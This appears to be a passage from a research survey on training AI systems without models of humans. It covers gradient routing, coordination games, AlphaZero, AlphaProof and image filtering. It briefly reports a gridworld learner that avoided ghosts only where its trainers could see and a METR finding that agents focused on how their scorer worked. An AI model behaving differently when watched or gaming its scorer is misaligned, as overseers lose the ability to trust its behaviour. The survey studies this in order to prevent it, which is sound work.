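Ordinarily, any training example can adjust any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restricted which parts of the network each example could adjust. The whole network still processes every example, but when the software works backwards from the error, it blocks corrections to certain weights. If examples about one subject can adjust only a reserved region of the network, knowledge of that subject should collect there, and the developer can delete the region when training ends.

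The method has an advantage over filtering when some examples have no label. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's internal state, but the words most closely aligned with that number afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. Once the reserved region has learned something useful, it also helps with related unlabelled examples. The rest of the network then has fewer errors to correct and is less likely to learn the same thing.

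In the main test, researchers trained a model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of the stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the total. When every such story was labelled, filtering withstood a little retraining on the removed subject better than routing did, but routing did better when some labels were missing. Routing also made the model worse at predicting all the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

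They also tried the method on a model with 700 million parameters, routing twenty tokens related to virology. At first, the deletion harmed performance on ordinary web text even more than on virology text. After a short repair on ordinary text and brief retraining on two virology documents, the loss was 0.03 higher than before the deletion on web text and 0.18 higher on virology. The removal was selective, but much of the initial effect on virology had disappeared.

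Another experiment comes closer to agent modelling. A learner moved around a grid containing a diamond, which its trainers wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they wanted it to avoid. The trainers could tell which one it had reached on only some squares, and the learner could see which squares those were. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts where its trainers would notice and to head for nearby ghosts elsewhere. This required only the crudest information about an overseer, but it was enough to make the rewards fail. Cloud and colleagues then routed the two behaviours to separate parts of the network and used only the part for diamonds. With labels on 5% of the squares, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

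### Cost and robustness

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea under the name selective gradient masking. They divide the training text into three groups:

- Text labelled as belonging to the forget domain adjusts only the reserved weights.
- Text known to be free of it runs with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
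- Everything else trains the whole network as usual.

At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They measured how well this copes with missing labels by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, carried no label. The finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore

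$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

With filtering, the figure would be 100%, because a filter passes on every unlabelled token. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, the restriction would hold better in larger systems, but even the largest model tested was very small by current standards.

In a second test, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They expressed the results as the share of computing that the method in effect wasted, so a 5% penalty means that an unfiltered model could have done equally well with 5% less computing. They compared masking to two filters. The weak one removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

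| | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be removed) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Neighbouring sciences | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative figures arose because the filtered models were trained on more general text, using the computing that filtering saved. A 99% penalty is equivalent to a 100-fold slowdown on the measure Rathi and Radford used for medicine, and a 95% penalty to a 20-fold slowdown. Masking therefore removed more biology than either filter, with little loss of general knowledge. It did considerable damage to neighbouring subjects, which matters more for agent modelling because so many other skills are related to it.

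The removal also lasted about as long as filtering when Shilov and colleagues trained the finished models on biology again. The masked model needed 92 million tokens to predict biology as well as an unfiltered one, as did the strictly filtered model. A model whose knowledge they had suppressed after training needed only 13 million. The researchers expect masking to be as vulnerable as filtering to knowledge supplied in the prompt.

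### Whether agent modelling could be confined

No one appears to have tried to confine agent modelling in this way. The idea is attractive because the method tolerates missing labels, whereas token filtering failed on the story of Noor, which had no words to label. A developer could label the passages that openly describe thoughts and leave Noor's story unlabelled. If absorption worked, the weights that had learned to track beliefs in the labelled passages would also respond to Noor's story, and training would do less to make the rest of the network track her beliefs.

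Masking also needs some text that is certain to be free of the forget domain. Shilov and colleagues used a tenth of the articles that weren't about biology. For agent modelling, this text would have to be material such as proofs and tables, and even those contain traces of their authors. The rest of the network would therefore learn to work without the reserved weights only on that kind of material, and not on ordinary text.

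The size of the reserved region is another difficulty. Biology made up under 4% of the Wikipedia text, and the region was correspondingly small, with 64 of the 4,096 units in each of the layers that held it. People's aims and beliefs affect a much larger share of what is written. A region big enough to hold everything learned from that text would contain much of the model's ability to read, and the penalty for deleting it would be far more than 5%. A small region would presumably absorb the most specialised knowledge, such as how to answer questions about nested beliefs, and leave simpler agent models in the rest of the network. The tracking of word order that Wu and colleagues disrupted would almost certainly stay there too, since every kind of text requires it.

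A developer might not want to delete the region permanently. The same training run can produce one model with the skill and one without, and a developer could use the first to translate people's wishes into specifications and the second to work on them. So far this involves a compromise between learning a subject well and removing it thoroughly. Under the settings that removed biology best, the model never learned the subject well, and its penalty was 85% before the deletion and 99% after. Looser settings reduced these penalties to 30% and 88%. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea by giving a shared core a small removable module for each restricted subject, so that one model can have several sets of capabilities.

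With either approach, the complete network exists before anyone removes information from it. If its builders fear what a system with models of humans might do, they have to keep that version secure, and they can't rely on it lacking those models while they test it.

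## Experiments: working with and against people without having learned from them

A system that never learned about people may still have to share a kitchen or a road with them, or negotiate with them. Games are a convenient way to measure how much its ignorance lowers its performance, because researchers can give people partners or opponents trained in different ways and compare the scores. The results range from no visible loss to a loss of about half the score.

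### Two cooks in one kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a test based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. Rohin Shah also argued that avoiding human models necessarily reduces performance a lot.

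Some of the agents learned through self-play, and others learned by playing with one another in a small population. A third kind learned about people indirectly. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between human players in each of five kitchens and trained a small network to imitate the play in half of these games. These agents then practised with the network, though in most kitchens they started with some self-play.

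The first test partner was a second imitator, trained on the other half of the games. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with this imitator. The imitator's clumsy play only partly explains the drop, because an agent that had trained with the same imitator scored much better with it. The agents that had practised with the first imitator came closer to that agent's score.

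Sixty people then played, each with one kind of agent. Practice with the imitator led to higher average scores in three of the five kitchens and similar scores in the other two. Its overall advantage over each other method was statistically significant. These results leave out 41 games that were incomplete or in which people mostly tried to confuse the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), so the benefit was less clear with real people than with the imitator.

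The self-play agents had developed habits that people don't share. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and stood waiting for soup there while their human partners filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved in one direction for each part of the job and kept colliding with people who came the other way. Self-play reinforces such habits. If two copies both walk clockwise, a copy that tries the other direction bumps into its partner and scores less, so training keeps both walking clockwise, even though it would work just as well if both walked anticlockwise.

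People coped partly by learning the agents' habits and getting out of their way. The scores therefore understate the penalty, because the human players did some of the adapting that a better partner would have done.

Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that searched for the best plan given a prediction of what their partner would do. These agents did well when they had an exact model of their partner, but they often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game when they used the first imitator to predict the second. This is only weak support for Kumar and Garrabrant's view that developers should model people very well or not at all, because the agents that learned by practice benefited from the same rough imitator.

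### Practising with many artificial partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, asked whether a varied set of artificial partners could replace data about people. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could develop different habits. They kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training, to represent different levels of skill. A new agent then trained with all 96 partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

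In the test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by this method and several others. The agents trained with the population earned the highest average score, well ahead of both self-play agents and agents trained with an imitator of human play. Training with an imitator improved on self-play by 4.5 standard errors, and training with the population improved on it by 12.3, roughly 2.7 times as much. People also preferred the population-trained agents as partners, though their preference over the imitator-trained agents was only just statistically significant.

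Data about people could still be useful despite this result. The imitator had learned from very little data, half of five recorded games per kitchen. Imitators are also imperfect substitutes for people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reports that they reproduced only part of the range of human play. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining varied partners with humanlike ones might work better. They had no ideal partner to compare with, so it is unclear how much of the penalty remained.

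The method also fails the stricter aim of keeping a learner from modelling agents of any kind. It removes human models by training the learner with artificial agents instead. The 96 partners ranged from skilled to hopeless and had different habits, so the learner could score well with all of them only by adjusting to the one it was with. Its memory let it use what that partner had done so far. The mixed population of rock-paper-scissors players creates the same incentive to adjust. Strouse and colleagues didn't probe the network for information about its partner, but it would be surprising if there were none.

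Even the exclusion of human data was incomplete, because the researchers chose the number of partners by testing six population sizes with an imitator of human play. Choosing one of six options passes on at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of information about people. That is a tiny amount, but it is an example of the selection pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

To satisfy the stricter aim, a developer would have to train the cook alone and then have it treat people as moving obstacles. None of these studies tried this. Training alone would be impossible in one of the five kitchens without changing the game, because a counter separates the cooks and neither can serve a soup or score a point without the other.

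### Unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar habits

A self-play agent could fail with a new partner for two reasons. It might not know the partner's habits, or the partner might lead it into situations it has never practised, such as a kitchen with plates on every counter. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents independently in each kitchen and compared how each agent scored with its usual partner and with the other nine. Then they repeated the training with one change, which was to start each game from a situation that had come up when independently trained agents played together. The agents still trained only with themselves, so they had no chance to learn a new partner's habits.

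| Kitchen | Usual partner | New partner | Gap | Gap after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Varied starts removed more than half of the total gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from a lack of practice in unusual situations, and that the game is a poor test of coordination. But in two of the kitchens, agents still lost about a quarter of their score when they played with a new partner.

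The new partners here were also artificial, which can hide a problem. Asymmetric Advantages shows no gap, but in that kitchen Carroll and colleagues' agents waited at the top pot while people filled the bottom one. If all agents trained by the same method use the top pot, they will work perfectly with each other and still fail with people.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Its generator can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens, and each agent practised in them with only a copy of itself. A habit such as "always use the top pot" is of little use when the pots are in different places in each kitchen. With real people, these agents outscored agents that had trained with a varied population in one kitchen, and people rated them the best partners of all the methods in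 the study. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training in many kitchens might recover most of the loss. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reported strong results with human partners from varying the training world.

This is encouraging for a developer who wants to leave out data about people, because much of the penalty in Overcooked seems to come from narrow training. But the improvement may not extend to tasks in which partners need to exchange information. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens where a cook has to work out the recipe from what its partner does, or where the two have to settle on a signal while they play. Practice in varied situations was not enough in these kitchens, and every method they tried struggled with many of them. They conclude that agents need to adapt to their partners during the game.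 *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes one way to do this, in which the agent is designed to model its partner by estimating which kind of strategy the partner is following, and then adjusts its own.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Competition can be easier than cooperation for a system that lacks models of humans. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that assumes a perfect opponent chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human blunders. In the cooperative game, an agent that assumes a perfect partner chooses a move that should earn it 8 points, but it gets only 1 if the human blunders.

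A human opponent's mistakes can therefore only help an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. If the game has several equilibria, players who trained separately don't need to have settled on the same one, because a strategy from any of them keeps its guarantee against an opponent who follows another. Neither advantage carries over to cooperative tasks, such as the one the two drivers face on the narrow road.

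The board game Diplomacy allows a direct comparison because it has versions for two players and for seven. Players move units on a map of Europe to compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, including another player's, but the support must match the move exactly. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the designers of the full game made sure nobody could win without help. In the "no-press" form that researchers usually study, players can't send messages, so they have to guess from one another's moves who will cooperate and how.

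*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, with no human games. In the two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It took 87% of the points, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. It was still a long way from perfect equilibrium play, since a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of the time.

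The seven-player version gave a very different result. A player with $C_i$ supply centres in a drawn game receives

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

of the points, and seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. When a single DORA played six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, it averaged 11.0%. When a single SearchBot played six copies of DORA, it averaged only 1.1%. Both agents were competent among their own kind, but neither could find allies among the other kind.

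DORA had the same problem with a separately trained version of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it a second time with different random numbers, and a single copy from either run averaged between 3% and 8% against six copies from the other. Each run had settled on its own conventions. An agent that learned first from human games and then improved by self-play averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots.

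### What the human games added

A year later, many of the same researchers tested DORA against people in the seven-player game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also introduced a new agent, Diplodocus, which uses human games throughout its training. It starts with a network that imitates human moves. When it plans, it models each player $i$ as choosing a strategy $\pi_i$ to maximise

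$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score given everyone else's strategies $\pi_{-i}$, $\tau_i$ is the imitator's strategy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's strategy $\pi_i$ departs from $\tau_i$. The player behaves much like the imitator when $\lambda$ is large and mostly pursues points when it is small. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of values of $\lambda$ and plays with a low value itself. It therefore has an explicit model of people who mostly follow human habits but avoid the worst mistakes.

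In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%. DORA averaged 13%, slightly less than an equal share, and its rating placed it 32nd among the 43 players with at least five games. A simpler agent, trained to respond as well as possible to a model that imitates human play, averaged 23%. Each agent played only 50 games, so these averages have standard errors of 3 or 4 points, but the difference between DORA and Diplodocus is unlikely to be due to chance. Training without human data roughly halved the score, and a fairly crude model of people appears to have been enough to recover most of the loss.

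Starting from human play helped an agent only slightly when it then trained freely by self-play. In games against a mixed group of other agents, it averaged 15%, compared with 13% for DORA. The average rose to 20% when the researchers stopped self-play from changing which moves the agent considered during training. Diplodocus averaged 28% to 29%. Self-play evidently pulled the agent away from the human conventions it had started with. The network may still have kept its information about people, because an agent can stop following a convention and still recognise it.

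### Whether the penalty shrinks with scale

Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. They argue that in games involving cooperation, even infinite computing power wouldn't guarantee good results with people. For example, an agent that invented its own language through self-play would almost certainly not invent English.

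Nobody appears to have measured how the penalty changes with network size, but there is some evidence about training length and the number of training partners. In seven-player Diplomacy, longer training made the pure self-play agents worse at predicting human moves. In Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues found that increasing the population from 4 partners to 32 raised soups delivered with an imitator from 8.4 to 10.6 per game, and that 128 partners raised it only to 10.8. Adding partners of the same kind seems to stop helping fairly soon, at least in a simple game. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population.

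A more capable system could reduce the penalty by learning from the people it meets. Suppose working with a team depends on 20 arbitrary conventions, each with two options, and each convention comes up 100 times. A system with no evidence about the team will guess about ten of them wrong at first, however intelligent it is. If it notices every mistake and remembers the correction, it makes about ten mistakes in 2,000 situations. If it cannot store or use information about people's habits, it keeps getting the same ten conventions wrong and makes about 1,000 mistakes.

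All the agents in these experiments lacked data about people to some degree, but none was prevented from modelling its partners. The measured penalties therefore reflect only the milder restriction, limiting data about people. A system prevented from modelling its partners could do much worse, especially when it works with the same people for a long time. The penalty for limiting data may well shrink as systems become more capable, but this would be because they acquire the human models that their developers had tried to leave out.

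### Which tasks carry the penalty

How much a system loses by not learning to model other agents depends on whether its best action changes with what particular people will do. The best action doesn't change in this way for a system that designs turbines, so none of these results suggests that it would lose anything. In two-player Diplomacy, an agent can do very well by preparing for the strongest replies, without knowing who its opponent is. In the seven-player game, an agent acting as an ally has to know which of several reasonable moves another player is about to make.

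Tasks that involve many people can require a crude statistical model of them without requiring predictions about any individual. Planning a bus timetable, for example, requires knowing how many passengers arrive at each stop, which a developer could give the system as a table of counts. A bus driver at a crossing, however, has to predict whether the person on the kerb will step out.

A developer can sometimes reduce the loss in performance by changing how people and the system divide the work. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the cooks can't get in each other's way, and one has to pass ingredients and plates to the other over a counter. The gap between usual and new partners there was 61 points, and varied practice reduced it to 8. In the ring-shaped kitchen, where the cooks constantly cross paths, the gap was still 71 points after varied practice. These results come from artificial partners,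 but they suggest that a system without human models would work best with people if both sides handed over materials and results at fixed points and otherwise kept out of each other's way.

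## Working systems trained with little or no data about people

Some well-known AI systems lose little or nothing by not knowing about people, because their tasks don't require them to work with anyone. Their developers left out data about people because it was unnecessary, unavailable or a privacy problem, not to prevent agent modelling. The systems are therefore good evidence of what such training can achieve, but weaker evidence about whether it prevents agent modelling.

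### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without using any human games. The researchers gave it the rules of each game and a way to represent the board. A separate copy learned each game by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent.

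AlphaZero's network receives a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. A search program uses both to explore possible continuations, and returns improved move probabilities $\boldsymbol\pi$. When the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower

$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

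The first term of AlphaZero's loss function penalises wrong forecasts of the game's outcome, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term trains the network to predict which move the search will choose. Because the same network and search play both sides, about half of those moves are the opponent's. Training therefore directly rewards the network for predicting another agent, although that agent is a copy of itself.

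AlphaZero learned without human games, which evidently didn't limit how well it could play. After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, then the champion chess program. It won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo. In Go, it needed eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The original AlphaGo had learned from databases of games, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains.

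AlphaZero, which trained without human data, also discovered the 12 most common human openings and played them frequently during training. Someone who had seen only its games could therefore have guessed something about how people play chess. People and AlphaZero found the same openings because they were working on the same problem, so a developer could hardly keep this information out without changing the task. But nothing in AlphaZero's training indicated that people play chess.

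Silver and colleagues studied how well AlphaZero played and which openings it found. The closest work to a test for agent models is the research on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Researchers mainly found a model of the game inside that program.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the network also receives the sequences of related proteins and, where available, the known structures of similar ones. It outputs the position of every atom except hydrogen, and its training involved neither an opponent nor any text.

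AlphaFold learned from the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, which researchers had determined by experiment, often after months or years of work on each. Its developers then used a trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept those with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on these and the experimental structures together.

In a 2020 competition to predict unpublished protein structures, AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

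Of these systems, AlphaFold has the training environment that is closest to agent-free. Its training data reflects some human decisions, such as which proteins biologists thought worth studying, but that information would be a poor basis for predicting what a person will do next. Nothing in its task rewards it for learning more about people.

Nobody appears to have tested AlphaFold for agent models, and the usual tests would be hard to apply. Probing for beliefs requires inputs that describe somebody's beliefs, and AlphaFold accepts only information about proteins. For the same reason, it can't take instructions or switch to another task. A STEM AI would have to accept descriptions of many problems, from which it could learn about the people who wrote them.

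### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics looks like a good compromise between AlphaFold's narrowness and a general system's breadth. The problems vary widely, but a computer can check every answer. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its theorem prover AlphaProof, it said that AI systems still struggled with general mathematics because of limits in reasoning and training data.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. It lost one point for each step, which encouraged short proofs, and succeeded only when it produced a complete proof that Lean accepted. The feedback was therefore independent of human opinion, as Shah thought feedback on results could be.

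But AlphaProof's earlier training relied heavily on human work. Its 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. It began learning from its own attempts only after that. Hubert and colleagues call the training on text "an essential foundation" for the later stages, because formal proofs are much scarcer than text. This is their judgement rather than a measured comparison with a prover trained without it.

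Even the stage in which AlphaProof learned from its own attempts depended on problems written by people. Self-play in chess can reach every other position from the standard starting one, but mathematics has no such starting point. The researchers therefore took about a million problems written in ordinary language and used a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate them into about 80 million formal ones. Many translations changed the original problem, but they were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the new statements.

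At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem. The two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, though AlphaProof took two or three days to find each solution.

Several of these problems required an answer as well as a proof. A Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Some of the candidates may have drawn on knowledge of what problem-setters like. For example, Olympiad answers tend to be tidy, and a competition problem almost certainly has a solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours. A prover that learned these patterns would have learned something about the committee that chooses the problems.

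Other technical tasks have designers too, even when they contain no characters. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in one technical evaluation appeared to be driven mainly by interest in how the scorer worked.

No published study seems to have tested AlphaProof for agent models. It would be fairly easy to test because, unlike AlphaFold, it processes text. Researchers could give its network short stories and train probes for the characters' beliefs, as Zhu and colleagues did with Mistral-7B. They could then compare the network before and after it learned from its own proofs, to see whether long training on pure mathematics had weakened whatever it had learned about people from text.

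### Photographs without people

Two image projects deliberately removed people from their training data. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) assembled about 1.4 million photographs without people for *PASS*, mainly to avoid using personal data without consent. They started with 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and kept the 17 million whose licences were permissive enough. They then removed unusable files and any images in which programs detected a face or body, which left 6 million. They took at most 80 images from each photographer, and paid annotators spent three weeks checking the result. The annotators flagged about 2% of the images because a person was still visible or for other reasons, such as a legible signature.

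The researchers trained networks on these photographs without labels, then on ordinary labelled photographs, many of which show people. The table compares the results with those for ImageNet, the standard dataset. Higher scores are better, and "body pose" means matching each visible part of a person to a point on a model of the body.

| Photographs in the first stage | Finding all objects | Finding people | Body pose |
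|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 38.7 | 55.5 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet with people removed | 38.4 | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| PASS | 38.0 | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| PASS method, people left in | 38.2 | 55.6 | not reported |

Leaving people out of the first stage of training made almost no difference, even to tasks about people. The stage still mattered, because a network that started from random weights failed to learn body pose at all. The network seems to have needed general visual skills, which it could learn about as well from photographs of streets and furniture.

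Once the networks had been trained on enough labelled images of people, they recognised people as well as networks that had seen them from the start. Leaving people out of the early training data therefore didn't hurt performance in the end, but it also didn't stop the networks from learning to recognise people later. Asano and colleagues didn't measure how quickly the networks caught up. With only four labelled images for each of 20 kinds of object, networks scored 57.6 if their first photographs contained no people and 59.8 if they did, which hints at a small early disadvantage. However, "person" is only one of those 20 categories, so the difference may have little to do with recognising people.

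Detecting a person in a photograph is also different from predicting what that person will do, and nobody appears to have tested these networks for information about goals or beliefs. The filters were designed to remove people and personal details, so photographs of animals could remain. The remaining photographs also still reflect what their photographers found interesting.

OpenAI's GLIDE generates images from captions. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, were concerned that people would use it to fake photographs, so they released only a small version, trained on data filtered to remove images of people. They also filtered out violent images and some hate symbols. They set the people filter to miss fewer than 1% of images of people, and found no misses in a sample of 1,024. But the original collection contained several hundred million images. If 100 million of them showed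 people, missing even 0.5% would leave half a million in the training set.

In adversarial tests, nobody could get the small model to draw a recognisable human, but it still learned some things about people from what they own. When the researchers asked for "toys for girls", it drew more pink toys and stuffed animals than when they asked for "toys for boys". It could have learned this from captions and pictures of toys that showed no children. This association is a small piece of a human model, and it shows how information about people can leak through man-made objects in practice, as Christiano expected.

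Information about people also leaked in through a second model, CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption. A generator can use these scores to adjust a picture step by step. When the researchers connected the filtered generator to a public version of CLIP, which had trained on unfiltered images, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions. CLIP worked about equally well with another public generator, so it was probably supplying most of the missing information. Similarly, a developer who connected a turbine-design system without human models to a general assistant would have to consider what the two could do together.

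The filtered model was also worse at drawing some things unrelated to people, such as the recycling symbol. Nichol and colleagues suspected that its smaller dataset was the cause. The unfiltered model was trained on a different collection of images, so comparing the two can't isolate how much removing people reduced performance. The PASS experiments, which compared datasets of similar size, suggest that this reduction can be very small.

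### What leads in mathematics and science

Hubinger hoped that a system confined to technical problems might be valuable enough to make up for its narrowness. That hope would be most convincing if specialised systems were clearly the best at technical problems, but in competition mathematics, general models have overtaken the specialised system AlphaProof.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores at the Olympiad from general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Each company's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, compared with 28 for AlphaProof and its partner system on the previous year's problems. Hubert and colleagues wrote in their paper that the Olympiad had so far remained out of reach for language models, which is no longer true.

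General models may have this lead partly because they get far more money and computing power. A fair test would give the same computing power to a general model and to one trained only on formal mathematics, but nobody seems to have published one. AlphaZero shows that a learner can sometimes succeed without any human examples. But a laboratory that wants the best mathematical system currently has no evidence that it should exclude data about people from training.

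The evidence from the natural sciences is more mixed. AlphaFold's success came from a network designed around the structure of proteins, and there is no comparable evidence that general language models have replaced such networks at predicting that structure. General models can contribute in other ways, such as reading researchers' papers and notes, which AlphaFold can't do.

The hope behind STEM AI therefore looks weaker than it did in 2020. General models now compete with specialised ones in mathematics and have many other uses, so the main reason to build a STEM AI would have to be that it is safer.

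### Learning from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They think that in fields such as mathematics and science, most of what can be learned from human data has already been extracted. In their view, future systems should learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results. They would base rewards on measured effects in the world, because a person who judges an action in advance may reject a good idea that they don't understand.

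If this is right, human text may become less important for building a capable system, and one of the proposed restrictions would then reduce capability much less. Fortune reported in early 2026 that Silver had since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience. The company's plans aren't evidence that the approach will work outside games and other tasks whose results a computer can check.

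A system trained without human data can still learn from interacting with people. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and activity over many months. They also suggest that people could supply rewards by reporting the effects of an action, such as whether a cake tasted good. An assistant trained this way could start with no human text and end up with a detailed model of one person's habits and preferences. The same method used in a turbine simulator would give the learner very little information about anyone.

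A system described as self-taught may have learned from human data before it began teaching itself. AlphaZero started from random weights, so it had learned nothing from people. AlphaProof had learned from human code and proofs before it generated its own proofs and, for the hardest problems, practised on variants written by another part of the system. Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof as an early example of learning from experience, which is fair for their purpose. But a developer who wants to keep a system from learning to model people cannot do so by adding self-generated tasks to a model already trained on text, because those tasks are not designed to remove what the model learned from the text.

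### What restriction would cost a developer

A learner without human examples has to find out more by trial and error, and how practical this is depends on the time and resources each trial takes. AlphaZero's training used about 2.9 billion positions for each game it learned, counting repeats. This was practical because a computer can play chess very quickly, although DeepMind still used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. A laboratory that ran 1,000 physical experiments a day would need almost 8,000 years for the same number of trials. A developer who gives up human knowledge and has no fast, accurate simulator will therefore need a method that learns from much less experience.

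In mathematics, AlphaProof's main period of learning from its own attempts took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues think training on this scale is beyond most academic groups. A prover that had never learned from human text would presumably have needed more computation, since it would have started with no guidance on which steps were worth trying.

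A restricted system also has fewer potential customers, even if it is just as good at technical work. Suppose training costs $1 billion, technical customers would pay $800 million, and everyone else would pay $4 billion for a system that can also write letters and answer questions. The general system makes a large profit, while the restricted one loses $200 million. The restricted system might still be worth building if it produced something exceptional, such as a cure for a major disease, but its developer would need patient investors.

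Hubinger also counted the loss of help with alignment research against STEM AI, and this loss is harder to express in money. A system without human models might still do some of the mathematics that alignment researchers use, such as proving a bound on how much a network can leak. It would be much less useful for judging whether an AI's answer is honest or manipulative. If the developer had also excluded models of agents in general, the system might not even help people inspect other AI systems, since working out what a system is trying to do is a form of agent modelling.

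These disadvantages would exist even if only one company were building advanced AI. Competition adds to them, because a developer that spends more on training or earns less from customers has less money for its next system, while its rivals can use their advantage to pull further ahead. An agreement that bound every developer could remove this pressure, but it wouldn't make experiments faster or enable a restricted system to help with alignment. It would also require a way to verify that nobody was secretly training on data about people.

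Developers who have accepted restrictions have usually given up little by doing so. For example, OpenAI removed images of people from the training data of the GLIDE model it released, which had 300 million parameters, but kept an unrestricted version with 3.5 billion parameters for itself.
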